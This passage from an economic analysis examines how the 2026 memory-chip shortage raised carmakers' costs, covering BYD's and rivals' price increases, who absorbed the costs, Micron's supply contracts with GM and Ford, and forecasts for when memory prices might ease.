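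Customers have to choose the package when they order the car. 智行汽车 described an unofficial team that offers to convert cars from version C to version B afterwards for 26,800 yuan, not including installation. The conversion works only on models with BYD's fast-charging system and doesn't include BYD's guarantee on city navigation. Few people are likely to pay more than twice the factory price for it, so buyers who decline the package when ordering mostly go without it.

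BYD also began to include God's Eye B in the list price of some larger cars. The Seal 08, a saloon that went on sale on 3 July for 196,900 to 239,900 yuan, has it in every version, according to 钛媒体's *比亚迪海豹08上市*. So does the Sealion 08, a sport utility vehicle that followed on 2 September at 229,900 to 279,900 yuan, according to 余's *22.99万元起售，比亚迪海狮08全系标配天神之眼B-辅助驾驶激光版* (2026). Buyers of these cars can't decline the package to avoid the cost of the extra memory, and they can't see what BYD charges for it. The package's separate price would be about 6% of the price of the cheapest Seal 08.

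BYD counted more than 2.85 million cars with driver assistance at the end of March, and 逆光狐狸 gives 3.72 million for August. These totals don't show whether fewer people chose version B after the price rose, because they cover all three versions of God's Eye, and most of the cars probably have version C, which is free.

The announcement also doesn't show what BYD charges in other countries, because it gave a price in yuan for Chinese customers. More than two-fifths of the cars BYD sold in the first nine months went abroad. Options, taxes and competing cars differ in each market, so the same rise in memory costs could lead to different prices.

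In November, rumours spread that BYD would replace the systems in versions B and C with Horizon's and stop making the current version C. BYD denied this on 4 November and said it would keep developing its own system, according to The Paper. BYD has also introduced its own driving chip, and a different processor could need more or less memory than the Orin-X. If BYD changes the computer in God's Eye B, later prices can't be used to track the cost of the same memory.

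## Did other carmakers raise prices, and did the increases last?

Many Chinese carmakers charged more in the first half of 2026, and BYD was not the first. Gasgoo reported in an article about a 30 April price notice that more than 15 makers of new energy cars had announced higher prices or smaller discounts since January. The changes ranged from 2,000 to 10,000 yuan per car, or 1.3% to 6.5% of the average selling price of a new energy car in October. Many of these changes did not last through June.

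### Which increases were about memory?

These are the increases for which the company, the product and at least a rough date are known.

| Company | What became more expensive | Increase | When | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exeed, Chery's premium brand | top lidar version of the ET5 | 5,000 yuan | March | none reported |
| Xiaomi | new SU7 | 4,000 yuan | spring | none reported |
| Harmony Intelligent Mobility Alliance | several models | not reported | spring | better lidar equipment |
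| BYD | God's Eye B option | 2,100 yuan | 1 May | memory |
| Changan Nevo | lidar versions of the Q07 | 3,000 yuan | 7 May | automotive chips |
| Huawei's Yinwang | advanced driving package | 3,000 yuan after subsidies | 1 July | memory |

Changan Nevo, an electric brand of the state-owned carmaker Changan, raised the list price of the car itself, which BYD had not done. Prices for three lidar versions of its Q07 rose by 1.7% to 1.9%, to between 159,800 and 179,800 yuan. Cars built before 7 May kept the old price, which gave customers a reason to buy over the May holiday. Nevo blamed the worldwide cost of automotive-grade chips, which include processors and other parts as well as memory.

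The 3,000 yuan could have covered much of the added memory cost at the time. After sales tax, Nevo keeps about 2,650 yuan. In January, Li Bin of Nio expected memory to add 3,000 to 5,000 yuan to the cost of a high-end new energy car. By that estimate, Nevo recovered between half and nine-tenths of the cost, or more if the Q07 has less memory than the cars Li had in mind. But by September, his figure for Nio's own cars had reached 10,000 yuan.

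Huawei sells its driving system to several carmakers through Yinwang, its 80%-owned subsidiary. Yinwang announced a price of 36,000 yuan for the advanced package from 1 July and the end of a 4,000-yuan discount, according to Huang (2026), in *Huawei’s Smart Driving Arm Raises Qiankun ADS Advanced Package Price, Adds Benefits*. Most customers pay far less because carmakers subsidise the package. The subsidised price rose from 12,000 to 15,000 yuan, or 25%, a slightly larger percentage increase than BYD's.

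If the earlier price was 32,000 yuan (36,000 less the discount), the subsidy must have grown from 20,000 to 21,000 yuan, so the carmakers paid 1,000 yuan of Yinwang's 4,000-yuan increase and customers paid the other 3,000. Yinwang named memory as the reason, but it also added insurance against accidents that happen while the system is driving, so some of the extra money pays for that. In May, after its own increase, BYD had promised similar cover for its city driving system.

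None of the six carmakers is known to have blamed lithium for its price increase, although lithium was also getting more expensive. Industry leaders usually mentioned lithium and chip costs together. Lu Fang, chairman of the carmaker Voyah, said that battery and chip costs were both rising fast and that a general increase in car prices was highly likely if this continued. Cui Dongshu of the China Passenger Car Association pointed to lithium and copper.

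Four of the six increases applied to lidar versions, lidar upgrades or a lidar option, which suggests that chips were at least part of the reason even where a company gave none. Higher lithium prices make every electric car more expensive to build, with or without lidar. Nevo's increase is the clearest evidence for chips, since versions of a single model normally have much the same body and battery. Exeed's 3.1% increase also applied to a lidar version. Xiaomi raised the price of a new generation of the SU7, so buyers may have been paying for a better car.

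### The reversal in June

By late June, many of the carmakers that had raised prices were reversing the increases. Citing industry sources, Huang (2026) reports in *Automotive memory and LFP material costs surge, impact seen with Chinese automakers*, published by the Taiwanese technology outlet DIGITIMES, that BYD raised its price and fifteen other makers followed. Tesla then effectively cut its prices, other brands left theirs unchanged, and customers moved to both. The makers that had raised prices quickly lowered them through disguised discounts.

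It is doubtful that all fifteen carmakers followed BYD, because Gasgoo had already counted more than 15 by about the time BYD's increase took effect, and Exeed had raised prices in March. The sources may have credited BYD with starting a wave that it joined, or a second group may have raised prices in May. Either way, BYD was by far the largest company to raise prices, and smaller carmakers probably felt safer charging more after it did.

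A disguised discount, such as a cheap loan, lowers what the customer pays without changing the list price. A customer who borrows 100,000 yuan for three years at 4% pays about 6,300 yuan in interest, so a carmaker that offers the same loan interest-free more than cancels a 3,000-yuan price increase. Free options, larger trade-in payments and help with insurance have the same effect. Carmakers like these offers because they can withdraw them quietly, and because they anger earlier buyers less than an open price cut does.

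The carmakers backed away from their price increases because they were losing customers, not because their costs had fallen. Lithium and memory prices were both still high in June, and Tesla's cars contain a lot of memory, so Tesla must have been accepting a lower profit per car unless it had savings elsewhere.

Price increases for options seem to have lasted longer. BYD was still charging 12,000 yuan for its package in October. Yinwang announced its increase on 22 June, when other companies were already reversing theirs. A customer who wants a particular driving system has to pay for that company's package or choose a different car, whereas anyone shopping for an ordinary electric car in China can compare dozens. But carmakers could have discounted the rest of the car without changing the option's price, so the customer's total bill might not have risen.

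### How competition divides a cost increase

Economists have a simple formula for how much of a cost increase buyers pay when many sellers compete:

*buyers' share = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)*

Demand elasticity is the percentage fall in the number of cars people buy when the price rises by 1%. Supply elasticity is the percentage fall in the number of cars carmakers offer when the amount they keep per car, after paying the added cost, falls by 1%.

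The formula works because the price settles where people buy as many cars as makers offer. Suppose an added cost equals 1% of a car's price, supply elasticity is 3 and demand elasticity is 1. If the price rises by 0.75%, people buy 0.75% fewer cars. Makers absorb the other 0.25% and, with a supply elasticity of 3, offer 0.75% fewer cars. The two decreases match, so buyers pay 75% of the added cost.

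| Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity | Buyers pay | Makers absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 25% | 75% |

Buyers and carmakers split the added cost, and the side that can more easily give up a sale pays less of it. When demand elasticity is 3, many people would keep their old car or buy a used one rather than pay more, so makers have to absorb half. On the average Chinese new energy car, 1% is 1,540 yuan, of which buyers would pay 1,155 yuan in the first row of the table and 385 yuan in the last.

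The last row is probably closest to China in 2026. A carmaker that has already built its factory saves little by leaving it idle, so it keeps producing at a lower profit, which keeps supply elasticity low in the short run. Over several years, carmakers can cancel models or close, which raises supply elasticity and shifts more of the cost to buyers. According to 张, small carmakers have little priority with chipmakers and have to buy at high spot prices, while large ones spread their costs over more cars, so some of the small ones may not survive. If the memory shortage lasts, Chinese buyers may therefore pay a larger share of the cost than they did in the first year.

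All this assumes that every maker's cost rises by the same amount at the same time. When all makers raise prices, customers who won't pay more have to wait, buy used or do without. A maker that raises prices alone loses many more customers, because they can buy a similar new car from another maker. For example, if a 2% increase by all makers cut sales by 2%, the same increase by one maker might cut its own sales by 10%.

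Memory prices rise for every carmaker, so in theory this cost should be easier to pass on to buyers than the cost of a problem at one company's factory. But the increase reached carmakers at different times, depending on when their contracts expired, and cars contain very different amounts of memory. The companies that raised prices first were therefore in roughly the same position as a company raising prices alone, and could lose customers to Tesla and the brands that held their prices.

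The formula also assumes that cars are identical and sell at a single market price. In practice, carmakers set their own prices, and some can pass on more of a cost increase because they have loyal customers or a scarce model. The formula is therefore more reliable for the direction of these effects than for exact percentages, especially as no one has measured the elasticities of the Chinese market during this shortage.

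### Who absorbed the rest

Parts suppliers often paid first, since many carmakers buy their memory inside finished computers and screens. Bosch's estimate of about €2 billion ($2.2 billion) in added memory costs is larger than GM's $2 billion for commodities, logistics and DRAM combined. Wu Yongqiao said his Chinese division might bear several billion yuan of Bosch's added costs. Adding Bosch's costs to the carmakers' could count some of the same money twice, because whatever Bosch recovers from its customers becomes part of their costs.

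Denso, Japan's largest parts maker, reported lower profit for the first half of its financial year although its revenue grew. Memory and other components had become much more expensive, according to *Denso sees profits hit by memory costs, seeks price pass-through* (Chiang, 2026). Denso said it would pass on some of the cost when necessary. Its profit fell, so it had evidently not recovered the full cost by September, and carmakers that buy from it may pay some of it in 2027.

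In China, the losses are clearest at companies whose cars use a lot of memory. Nio's added costs came to about 1.5 billion yuan in the second quarter. Xpeng's revenue grew by 19.1% in the third quarter to 24.28 billion yuan, but its net loss widened to 870 million yuan from 380 million a year earlier. That was still less than the 1.34 billion yuan it lost in the second quarter, even though memory prices had risen. Xpeng's chairman, He Xiaopeng, complained that most of what carmakers saved through better technology went to the companies selling them memory and lithium.

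China's car industry earned a profit margin of 3.3% in the first nine months of 2026, according to Yicai Global. That is higher than the 1.5% for vehicle makers in the first half, probably because the broader figure includes parts companies. A vice president at a large carmaker calculated that an average cost increase of 5,000 yuan per car would cost a company selling 300,000 cars a year 1.5 billion yuan. That increase is 3.2% of the average new energy car's price, which is about the same as the industry's profit margin.

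Toyota's figures are much larger but are weaker evidence about memory. Higher prices for materials reduced its operating profit by 465 billion yen ($2.9 billion) between April and September, according to 日本時事新聞's *トヨタ、通期営業益予想を3兆9000億円に上げ 関税負担軽減で北米が黒字に* (2026). Toyota expected the amount to reach 1.325 trillion yen for the year to March 2027, or about $870 for each of the 9.7 million vehicles it planned to sell. It blamed events in the Middle East for about a quarter of the total.

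If that figure includes memory, memory is probably a small part of it. Huayuan puts the memory in a Japanese car at $30. If the price doubled or tripled, that memory would cost $30 to $60 more, or 3% to 7% of the $870. Even at six times the old price, the increase would be only 17% of the $870. Toyota expected to lose 860 billion yen to materials in the second half of the year, almost twice as much as in the first, a pattern similar to GM's.

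The weaker yen added 685 billion yen to Toyota's operating profit in the first half. Toyota reported a 9.2% rise in profit, but without currency and similar effects, profit would have fallen by 195 billion yen. A Chinese carmaker doesn't get a similar currency gain on cars it sells at home.

In February, Honda was watching the supply of memory chips and rare earths for problems, according to Morningstar's *Honda's Car Business Suffers Loss as EV Impairments Mount*, but it gave no cost for either. The main problem in its car business at the time was the falling value of its investments in electric vehicles.

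In October, Ford raised its forecast of added commodity costs for 2026 by about $500 million, to roughly $2.5 billion, according to Whiston's *Ford Earnings* (2026). trend's *Ford übertrifft Gewinnerwartungen trotz hoher Rohstoffkosten* (2026) reports that Ford cited chips, copper, steel and fuel, and said the war in Iran was raising freight costs across the industry. Like GM, Ford still made more money than a year earlier, with adjusted operating profit up 2.8% in the third quarter, partly because its electric vehicle business lost $352 million less.

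These companies differ in size and report different costs, but most absorbed much of the increase at first. DIGITIMES reported in July that carmakers across the industry were likewise accepting higher chip costs while trying to protect their supply (Huang, 2026, *AI memory squeeze pushes automakers to shield supply chains*).

### Lithium, metals and other costs

In China, lithium is the cost most easily confused with memory, because the two rose together until May. A tonne of lithium carbonate, the compound that battery makers buy, cost 75,000 yuan in mid-2025. The price passed 170,000 yuan in February 2026 and 200,000 in mid-May, then fell to about 90,000 by mid-November, according to Yicai.

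The effect on a car depends on the size of its battery. An electric car with a 60-kilowatt-hour battery needs very roughly 36 kilograms of lithium carbonate. At the May peak, that amount cost 4,500 yuan more than in mid-2025. By November, the difference was only about 540 yuan. Nio's estimate of 3,000 to 4,000 yuan for its batteries is close to the peak figure, which makes sense because carmakers pay for cells some time after the lithium price moves.

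In May, lithium added about as much to the cost of an ordinary electric car as memory did to a well-equipped one, and more than memory did to a basic one. By November, memory added more than lithium, because memory had become even more expensive and most of the lithium increase had disappeared. A carmaker that raised prices in May because of lithium would have had little reason to keep them high in the autumn.

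Other parts became more expensive as well:

- Connectors: TE Connectivity raised its prices by 5% to 12% in January, and by about 11% on average for authorised customers in July. Molex charged up to 30% more for some high-voltage and high-speed products.
- Metals: between November 2025 and May 2026, copper rose by about 25%, aluminium by 26% and silver by 58%, according to a price notice from the connector maker Amphenol.
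- Tyres: more than 60 tyre companies announced increases after the start of September, mostly of 2% to 5%. Rubber had reached its highest price in nine years, according to Gasgoo's *Price Hike Notices Keep Coming as Auto Industry Hits a Cost Wall* (2026).
- Plastics: Kingfa, a large Chinese producer, added between 1,000 and 2,500 yuan per tonne in October because of high oil prices.

Some of these increases are smaller per car than they sound. If a car contains 200 kilograms of plastics and their price rises by 2,000 yuan a tonne, the car costs 400 yuan more to build. A 5% increase on a 1,600-yuan set of tyres adds at most 80 yuan. Both amounts are far below Bosch's estimates of the added memory cost for a car with advanced driver assistance, but in a basic car, plastics, tyres and metals together can add more than memory does.

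Reports by the banks HSBC and UBS estimate that higher prices for lithium, chips and metals together add 6,000 to 14,000 yuan to the cost of a medium-sized electric car with modern software and driver assistance. That is 4% to 9% of the average price of a new energy car. Buyers would have noticed if carmakers had passed on all of it.

### Can a memory effect be seen in new-car prices?

In the United States, memory is too small a cost to show up in average vehicle prices. If its price tripled and buyers paid the whole increase, the average new vehicle would cost only about 0.3% more, an increase of less than 0.03% a month if spread over a year. The consumer price index for new vehicles can't isolate a change that small. To compare similar vehicles, the Bureau of Labor Statistics subtracts the value of added equipment, but the index still combines every cause of a price change.

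Average selling prices also change with the mix of vehicles sold, so the carmakers' own pricing figures are a better guide. Ford expected its prices to rise by roughly 1% in 2026, up from about 0.5% in its July forecast, while GM expected a rise of around 0.5%. Ford's forecast rose as its costs did, which is consistent with Ford passing some of those costs on.

Ford's quarterly results make that explanation less convincing. Pricing added $100 million to its third-quarter profit, only 0.2% of its $49.5 billion in revenue. Its electric vehicle division gained $200 million from pricing, so pricing must have reduced profit in the rest of the company by about $100 million. Chips, steel and freight also became more expensive for Ford's petrol trucks, so a general pass-through of costs should have raised their prices too. Whiston gives another reason why Ford's prices have held up. Ford now aims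 to keep 50 to just over 60 days' supply of its F-150 pickup instead of 80 to 100, so dealers have fewer trucks and less need to discount them.

Comparing a carmaker's price gains with its added costs doesn't show how much of those costs it passed on to buyers, because the gains include price changes it would have made anyway. For Ford, a 1% price gain on a year of revenue at its third-quarter rate would be almost $2 billion, or nearly 80% of its added commodity costs. GM's price gain of about $0.8 billion is 40% of its added commodity costs.

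Tariffs had a clearer effect on American prices. Toyota's North American business made an operating profit of 166.1 billion yen between April and September, after a loss of 67.8 billion yen a year earlier. Toyota attributed the change to a lighter tariff burden and to price revisions. It had also blamed tariffs for the region's loss in the previous financial year, so it probably raised prices mainly to offset them. GM's tariff bill is roughly $700 to $1,000 per vehicle, several times the likely added cost of memory.

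In China, average car prices fell while memory costs rose. The average price of a new energy car fell by 16% between 2023 and October 2026, or about 5% a year. Passenger car sales within China fell by 27.1% in October from a year earlier. Yicai and 张 both found that carmakers could hardly pass on their costs in such a market and kept offering discounts.

The memory shortage may have raised car prices even though the average fell. An extra 1,000 to 3,000 yuan per car would be 0.6% to 1.9% of the average price, which is less than prices have been falling each year, so cars might have become cheaper even faster without the shortage. A shift towards smaller cars could also have lowered the average. Exports also reduced the pressure to recover costs at home. They made up 35% of Chinese manufacturers' passenger car sales in October, up from 19% a year earlier.

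TrendForce warned of "shrinkflation", in which customers get less for the same money, if carmakers have to rely on expensive chips from the spot market. The average selling price would not reflect the loss of a screen or a driving feature if the car's price stayed the same.

The effect of memory is easiest to see in the price difference between versions of the same car. Metals, lithium and general discounts affect all versions of a model similarly, so they mostly cancel out. The price gap between the Q07 with and without lidar grew by 3,000 yuan in May, and the extra cost of BYD's city driving system grew by 2,100 yuan. Other chips and the lidar itself may explain some of the change at Nevo, but lithium and steel are unlikely to. These are list prices, however, and a dealer could have undone the Q07 increase by taking 3,000 yuan off the lidar version in June.

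## How are carmakers securing memory, and when might prices ease?

A carmaker can decide how much of a cost increase to pass on to buyers, but it can't finish a car without memory chips. In July 2026, GM, Ford and seven parts and chip suppliers announced multi-year contracts with Micron. The contracts secure a supply of chips, but the chips may still be expensive.

GM has good reason to put memory supply ahead of price. It makes very roughly $4,500 in profit per vehicle in North America, so each vehicle it can't build costs it about as much as paying $140 more for memory in each of 32 others.

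### GM's agreement with Micron

The agreement of 1 July covers three kinds of memory, according to the announcement by Micron (2026):

- Low-power DRAM is the working memory for the driver assistance computer and the central screen.
- NOR flash keeps its contents without power, like NAND, but a processor can run a program directly from it without copying the program into DRAM first. This makes it useful for the code that starts a car's computers. It costs much more per bit than NAND, so carmakers use it in small amounts.
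- UFS storage is the faster kind of packaged NAND flash, for maps, software and recordings.

Mary Barra said the deal "strengthens our access to critical memory technologies" and lets GM integrate them more deeply into its vehicles. Micron and GM will also test future memory products together, which could help GM approve new chips sooner.

Micron linked the agreement to its factory in Manassas, Virginia, where it has spent $2 billion on modernisation. The factory has started making DDR4 for cars and other long-lived products, according to the transcript in Micron's *MU Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026). This helps GM if its vehicles still need this older memory, which other chipmakers are phasing out.

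GM and Micron did not disclose the contract's price, volume or length. In June, Micron said its automotive agreements generally run for three years and most others for five. Fortune (2026) reports five years for all the agreements, but Micron's own account is more reliable. Reuters' *Micron, GM sign semiconductor supply agreement for vehicles* (2026) links the deal to demand from AI data centres, which had tightened supply.

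### Ford and the parts suppliers

Ford's agreement followed on 6 July. Micron (2026) described it in similar terms, as a long-term supply of memory and storage for Ford's next generation of vehicles. On 16 July, Micron (2026) named seven more customers: Qualcomm, Visteon, Harman, Joynext, Denso, Astemo and Hyundai Mobis. Their contracts also help carmakers without their own agreements, because many carmakers buy memory already installed in screens and computers.

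With GM and Ford, that makes nine companies. Micron had said in June that it had signed 16 agreements, four with very large customers, three with medium-sized ones and the other nine with smaller automotive customers. The nine companies therefore seem to account for all the automotive agreements Micron had at the time.

Most of these contracts probably limit how much the price can change. Micron calculated a minimum revenue of about $100 billion from 14 of the 16 agreements, and it calculates a minimum only for contracts with a fixed price or a price range. The other two seem to follow the market price. Even if both are automotive, the remaining seven of the nine automotive contracts must have a fixed price or a range.

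GM and Ford could be the two exceptions. Micron said its agreements with the seven suppliers gave greater certainty about supply and pricing, but in its announcements about GM and Ford it mentioned only supply. This is only weak evidence, since companies choose the wording of press releases for many reasons.

### Paying for chips whether or not you need them

Micron's agreements are "take-or-pay" contracts, under which the customer pays for an agreed volume even if it doesn't need it all. In return, Micron commits to supplying that volume, so the customer no longer has to compete for it every quarter.

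Customers also put up money in advance, committing $22 billion under the first 16 agreements. About $18 billion is in cash and $4 billion in letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay if the customer doesn't. Micron will return the cash in the later part of the contracts. Until then it can spend the money freely, as S&P Global (2026) notes, so customers are in effect lending to their supplier. Fortune says customers who abandon their agreements lose their deposits. Micron did not say how much of the money came from automotive companies.

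The largest agreements set a minimum and a maximum price. To use made-up figures, a carmaker might agree to buy 10 million gigabytes a year at the market price, but never for less than $6 or more than $12 per gigabyte.

| Market price per gigabyte | Gigabytes needed | Cost with the contract | Cost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16 | 10 million | $120 million | $160 million |
| $9 | 10 million | $90 million | $90 million |
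| $4 | 10 million | $60 million | $40 million |
| $4 | 8 million | $60 million | $32 million |

The contract saves money only if the market price rises above the ceiling. In the last row, car sales have fallen as well, and the carmaker pays for two million gigabytes it can't use.

Micron generally set the price ceilings in its largest agreements at the market price of the second quarter of 2026. By then, according to TrendForce, conventional DRAM cost 4.4 to 4.8 times what it had in the third quarter of 2025. If TrendForce's forecasts for the rest of 2026 are right, a customer with such a ceiling would pay 20% to 26% less than the market price at the end of the year, but still several times the price in the third quarter of 2025. Micron said that even at the agreements' floor prices, its gross margin would be well above that of its best quarter in any earlier boom.

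### Stocks, second sources and redesign

A long contract is only one option. Huang reported in July that high chip prices were making carmakers rethink how they buy.

Holding more stock is the simplest alternative. If GM builds 3.5 million vehicles a year with $210 of memory in each, three months' supply costs about $180 million. GM can afford that, but it may not find the extra chips during a shortage. If it bought them at the peak and prices then halved, it would have overpaid by about $90 million. Stocks also run out, and Nio's supply from 2025 softened the price increase for only about one quarter.

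A carmaker can also certify a second source, another manufacturer whose chip can replace the first. Memory makers follow common standards, so two LPDDR4 chips from different companies may have the same connections and work with the same processor. But the carmaker still has to test the new chip in its own computer. If safety validation takes two to three years, a company that started in early 2026 would finish in 2028 or 2029, perhaps after the worst of the shortage.

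China's CXMT is the most obvious second source, since it is the largest DRAM maker after the big three. But Bosch says CXMT quotes the same automotive prices as Samsung and Micron, so a second source mainly protects a carmaker if one supplier stops production or runs out.

CXMT is also a riskier choice for American carmakers than for Chinese ones. Starting in December 2027, a 2022 law bars US federal agencies from buying certain electronics that contain CXMT chips. GM sells vehicles to government fleets, so it would have to keep those chips out of some vehicles or avoid them altogether.

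Redesigning a computer for newer memory gives the carmaker access to chips that manufacturers will keep making for longer. An older processor may not support LPDDR5, which uses different voltages and signals from LPDDR4. In that case, the carmaker needs a new processor and circuit board, and another round of software tests. After the redesign, it will compete with data centres for much of the same memory. Newer memory may not be cheaper per bit either. Micron expects the move from LPDDR5 to LPDDR6 to raise the cost of each bit, and its agreements let it negotiate higher prices for new products.

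Engineers can reduce the memory a car needs by storing a neural network's weights less precisely. A network with eight billion weights takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and eight gigabytes at one byte. But lower precision can make the network worse at recognising pedestrians or lane markings, so the carmaker has to test the system again. The carmaker could also save memory by leaving out a large screen or an AI assistant, but it might lose customers.

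Micron said that its server customers had made a similar compromise, accepting slower growth in DRAM per server so that they could build more servers. For carmakers, however, the spread of driver assistance will work against any savings in memory. Micron expects cars with Level 2+ or higher to grow from just over 20% of the market in 2026 to more than 40% by 2030.

### Why BYD's own chip still needs memory

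BYD has designed its own driving processor, the Xuanji A3, but it still has to buy DRAM. The processor needs separate memory chips to hold camera frames and its neural network's weights. Factories that make processors are not set up to make the tiny capacitors in DRAM.

Processors have some memory of their own, called SRAM. It is very fast, but each bit usually needs six transistors, so it takes up a lot of space. On a typical 4-nanometre process, the type used for the Xuanji A3, each bit covers about 0.021 square micrometres. At that size, 32 gigabytes would need around 5,800 square millimetres of silicon, nearly seven times the area of the largest chip that standard equipment can print.

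BYD's own processor could still help indirectly. If it costs less than Nvidia's, the saving can offset part of the rise in memory prices. BYD can also choose which generations of memory the processor supports and design its software to use less memory. But if the new system runs larger neural networks, it may well need more DRAM.

### How this shortage differs from earlier ones

The car chip shortage of 2021 to 2023 stopped factories worldwide. Carmakers had cancelled chip orders early in the pandemic, and chipmakers gave the capacity to companies that made laptops and other electronics. When car sales recovered sooner than expected, little capacity was left. Many of the missing parts were microcontrollers, small chips that control things like windows, airbags and engines and often cost only a few dollars.

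In September 2021, AlixPartners estimated that carmakers would build 7.7 million fewer vehicles that year and lose $210 billion in revenue. GM stopped work at most of its North American assembly plants for part of that month. In mid-2022, it still had about 95,000 vehicles with missing parts. GM also sold some vehicles without features such as heated seats, but memory is harder to leave out because a car's central screen doesn't work without DRAM.

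The lost production raised car prices far more than expensive memory could. US consumer prices for new vehicles rose by almost 12% in 2021, as buyers competed for the few cars dealers had. If memory prices tripled, car prices would rise by about 0.3% at most.

The disruption at Nexperia in 2025 was shorter and had a political cause. Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, makes simple chips such as diodes and transistors and packages most of them in China. In late September, the Dutch government took control of important decisions at the company, and China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory. Honda had to stop production in Mexico. China began allowing exports again in November.

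Nexperia's problems cost GM about $100 million in one quarter. Memory probably cost GM an extra $31 million to $150 million a quarter on average in 2026, so the two are similar in size. But the memory cost has continued and was probably still growing at the end of the year.

So far, the memory shortage has mainly raised costs. GM, BYD, Nio and Denso have reported higher expenses from it, but no large carmaker appears to have stopped an assembly line because it ran out of memory. In 2026, memory makers have mostly sold to whoever accepted the new price, whereas in 2021 many carmakers couldn't get chips even if they offered to pay more. Carmakers can afford to pay several times more for memory because it makes up so little of a car's cost.

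Micron's accounts suggest that carmakers were probably not getting much less memory than before. Revenue at its automotive and embedded unit rose by 71% in the quarter it reported in June, and Micron said the unit had both shipped more memory and charged more for it. The unit's gross margin rose from 68% to 79%. If the cost of making each bit stayed the same, the average price per bit rose by about 52% and shipments grew by about 12%. Customers also bought more expensive products, and if those cost more per bit to make, the average price rose by more than 52% and shipments grew by less than 12%. Industrial customers buy from the same unit, so these figures don't show exactly how much memory carmakers received.

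Carmakers could still have to stop production, especially of cars that depend on older DDR4 or LPDDR4 memory. Once Samsung and SK Hynix stop making these chips, a carmaker could run out of them unless it has redesigned its cars' computers or secured a long-term supply, even if DRAM in general has become easier to buy.

### When the new factories open

Memory makers are building new factories, but few will produce much before 2028. The dates below come from Micron's and SK Hynix's earnings reports. Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) describes Micron's plans in more detail, and Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) does the same for SK Hynix.

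| Factory | Company | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| M15X, South Korea | SK Hynix | full capacity by the end of 2026, to make more HBM4 |
| Yongin, South Korea, first phase | SK Hynix | full-scale operation in 2027 |
| Tongluo, Taiwan, existing building | Micron | significant shipments in mid-2027 |
| Idaho, first factory | Micron | first wafers in mid-2027 |
| Idaho, second factory | Micron | first wafers in late 2028 |
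| Japan, DRAM expansion | Micron | first output in the second half of 2028 |
| Singapore, NAND factory | Micron | first output in the second half of 2028 |
| New York, first factory | Micron | first wafers in 2030 |

Customers won't be able to buy many more chips right after the first wafer, because processing a wafer takes months and a new factory needs even longer to install all its machines and reduce the number of faulty chips. Carmakers then have to approve chips from the new site. They may benefit sooner if Micron moves other customers' orders to Idaho and frees capacity in factories that carmakers have already approved.

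SK Hynix can also slow its expansion if demand weakens. It plans to finish the outer structures of its new factories early, but to open the clean rooms in stages and install machines according to demand, according to *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권 and 박, 2026). Micron also said it would adjust its supply plans to the market. Both companies have good reason to avoid another glut after the losses of 2023, so new factories may not bring cheaper memory as soon as they open.

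### What memory makers expect

SK Hynix's forecast is the most pessimistic for memory buyers. It expects demand to exceed supply through 2030, and its signed contracts already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. On its October earnings call, it said its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out until 2029. But this includes orders it was still negotiating, according to 董 (2026), *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*.

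The company also said customers wanted more than twice what it could supply. It was answering a question about HBM, so the figure doesn't describe all memory. Customers may ask for more than they need during a shortage because they expect to receive only part of their order.

This forecast depends on very high spending on AI. SK Hynix expects the big cloud companies to raise their capital spending by more than 60% in 2027 and the market for AI data centre infrastructure to grow by 40% a year until 2030. At that rate, the market would almost quadruple between 2026 and 2030.

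Micron's chief executive said in September that he could not see when supply and demand would return to balance. The company expects the industry's DRAM shipments, measured in bits, to grow by a little over 20% in both 2027 and 2028, but it still expects a shortage. The shortage forecast assumes that AI companies will keep buying more memory each year.

A moderate slowdown in demand growth could end even a large memory shortage by 2028 or 2029. If supply grows by 22% a year, demand growth of 25% would put demand about 2.5% further ahead of supply each year, while demand growth of 15% would let supply gain about 6% a year on demand. But memory makers would probably respond to the slowdown by delaying some of their expansion, which would keep prices higher for longer.

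Both companies gain if customers believe them, because a buyer that expects a shortage until 2030 is more likely to sign a five-year contract, pay a deposit and accept a high floor price. Micron had signed 26 agreements by the end of September, with $32 billion in deposits and other commitments. On its September earnings call, Micron said that customers had committed to more than 75% of its 2027 output. *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028* (Wang, 2026) reports that Samsung had signed five-year agreements with five large data centre customers by July and was close to signing with five more.

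SK Hynix's shareholders also gained when its shares rose by 10.9% on the day of its October forecast, though the shares were still down by just over half from their mid-year peak. Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, attributes the earlier fall to fears that AI spending would slow. The Bank of Korea estimated that South Korea's exports could be as much as $100 billion lower than forecast if American technology companies cut their spending on infrastructure.

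The companies' forecasts may still be right. They see their customers' orders before anyone else, and customers have backed those orders with billions of dollars in cash. But the companies also have a strong interest in what they predict, so the independent forecasts deserve at least as much weight.

### What independent analysts expect

TrendForce expects DRAM prices to level off in 2027 and fall in 2028. On 18 November 2026, it forecast that conventional DRAM prices would rise by 5% to 10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3% to 8% in the second and 0% to 5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes. These increases would leave prices 8% to 31% higher at the end of 2027 than a year earlier. Counterpoint Research expects prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027.

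A week later, TrendForce lowered its forecasts of the industry's revenue. It now expects DRAM revenue of $1.153 trillion in 2027, up 69%, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). That growth is consistent with stable prices because much of it comes from increases that have already happened. TrendForce's figures imply revenue of about $682 billion for 2026, with roughly $238 billion of it in the fourth quarter. If quarterly revenue stayed at that level, the 2027 total would be 40% higher than in 2026.

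TrendForce lowered its forecast because some cloud companies had begun to reduce their orders for server memory and solid-state drives in the fourth quarter. It expects other cloud companies to buy the DRAM instead, so supply should stay tight. That assumption is the weak point in its 2027 forecast, because if several large customers cut their orders at once, the others might not want enough extra memory to make up the difference.

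TrendForce's earlier assumptions about AI spending were probably too high. In August, it forecast that the big cloud companies' capital spending would rise 50% in 2027 and that memory's share of it would grow from 47% to 68%. Spending on memory would then more than double, while spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, would fall by about 9%. Unless nearly all the extra memory spending came from higher prices, cloud companies would be buying much more memory but would have little use for it without more processors.

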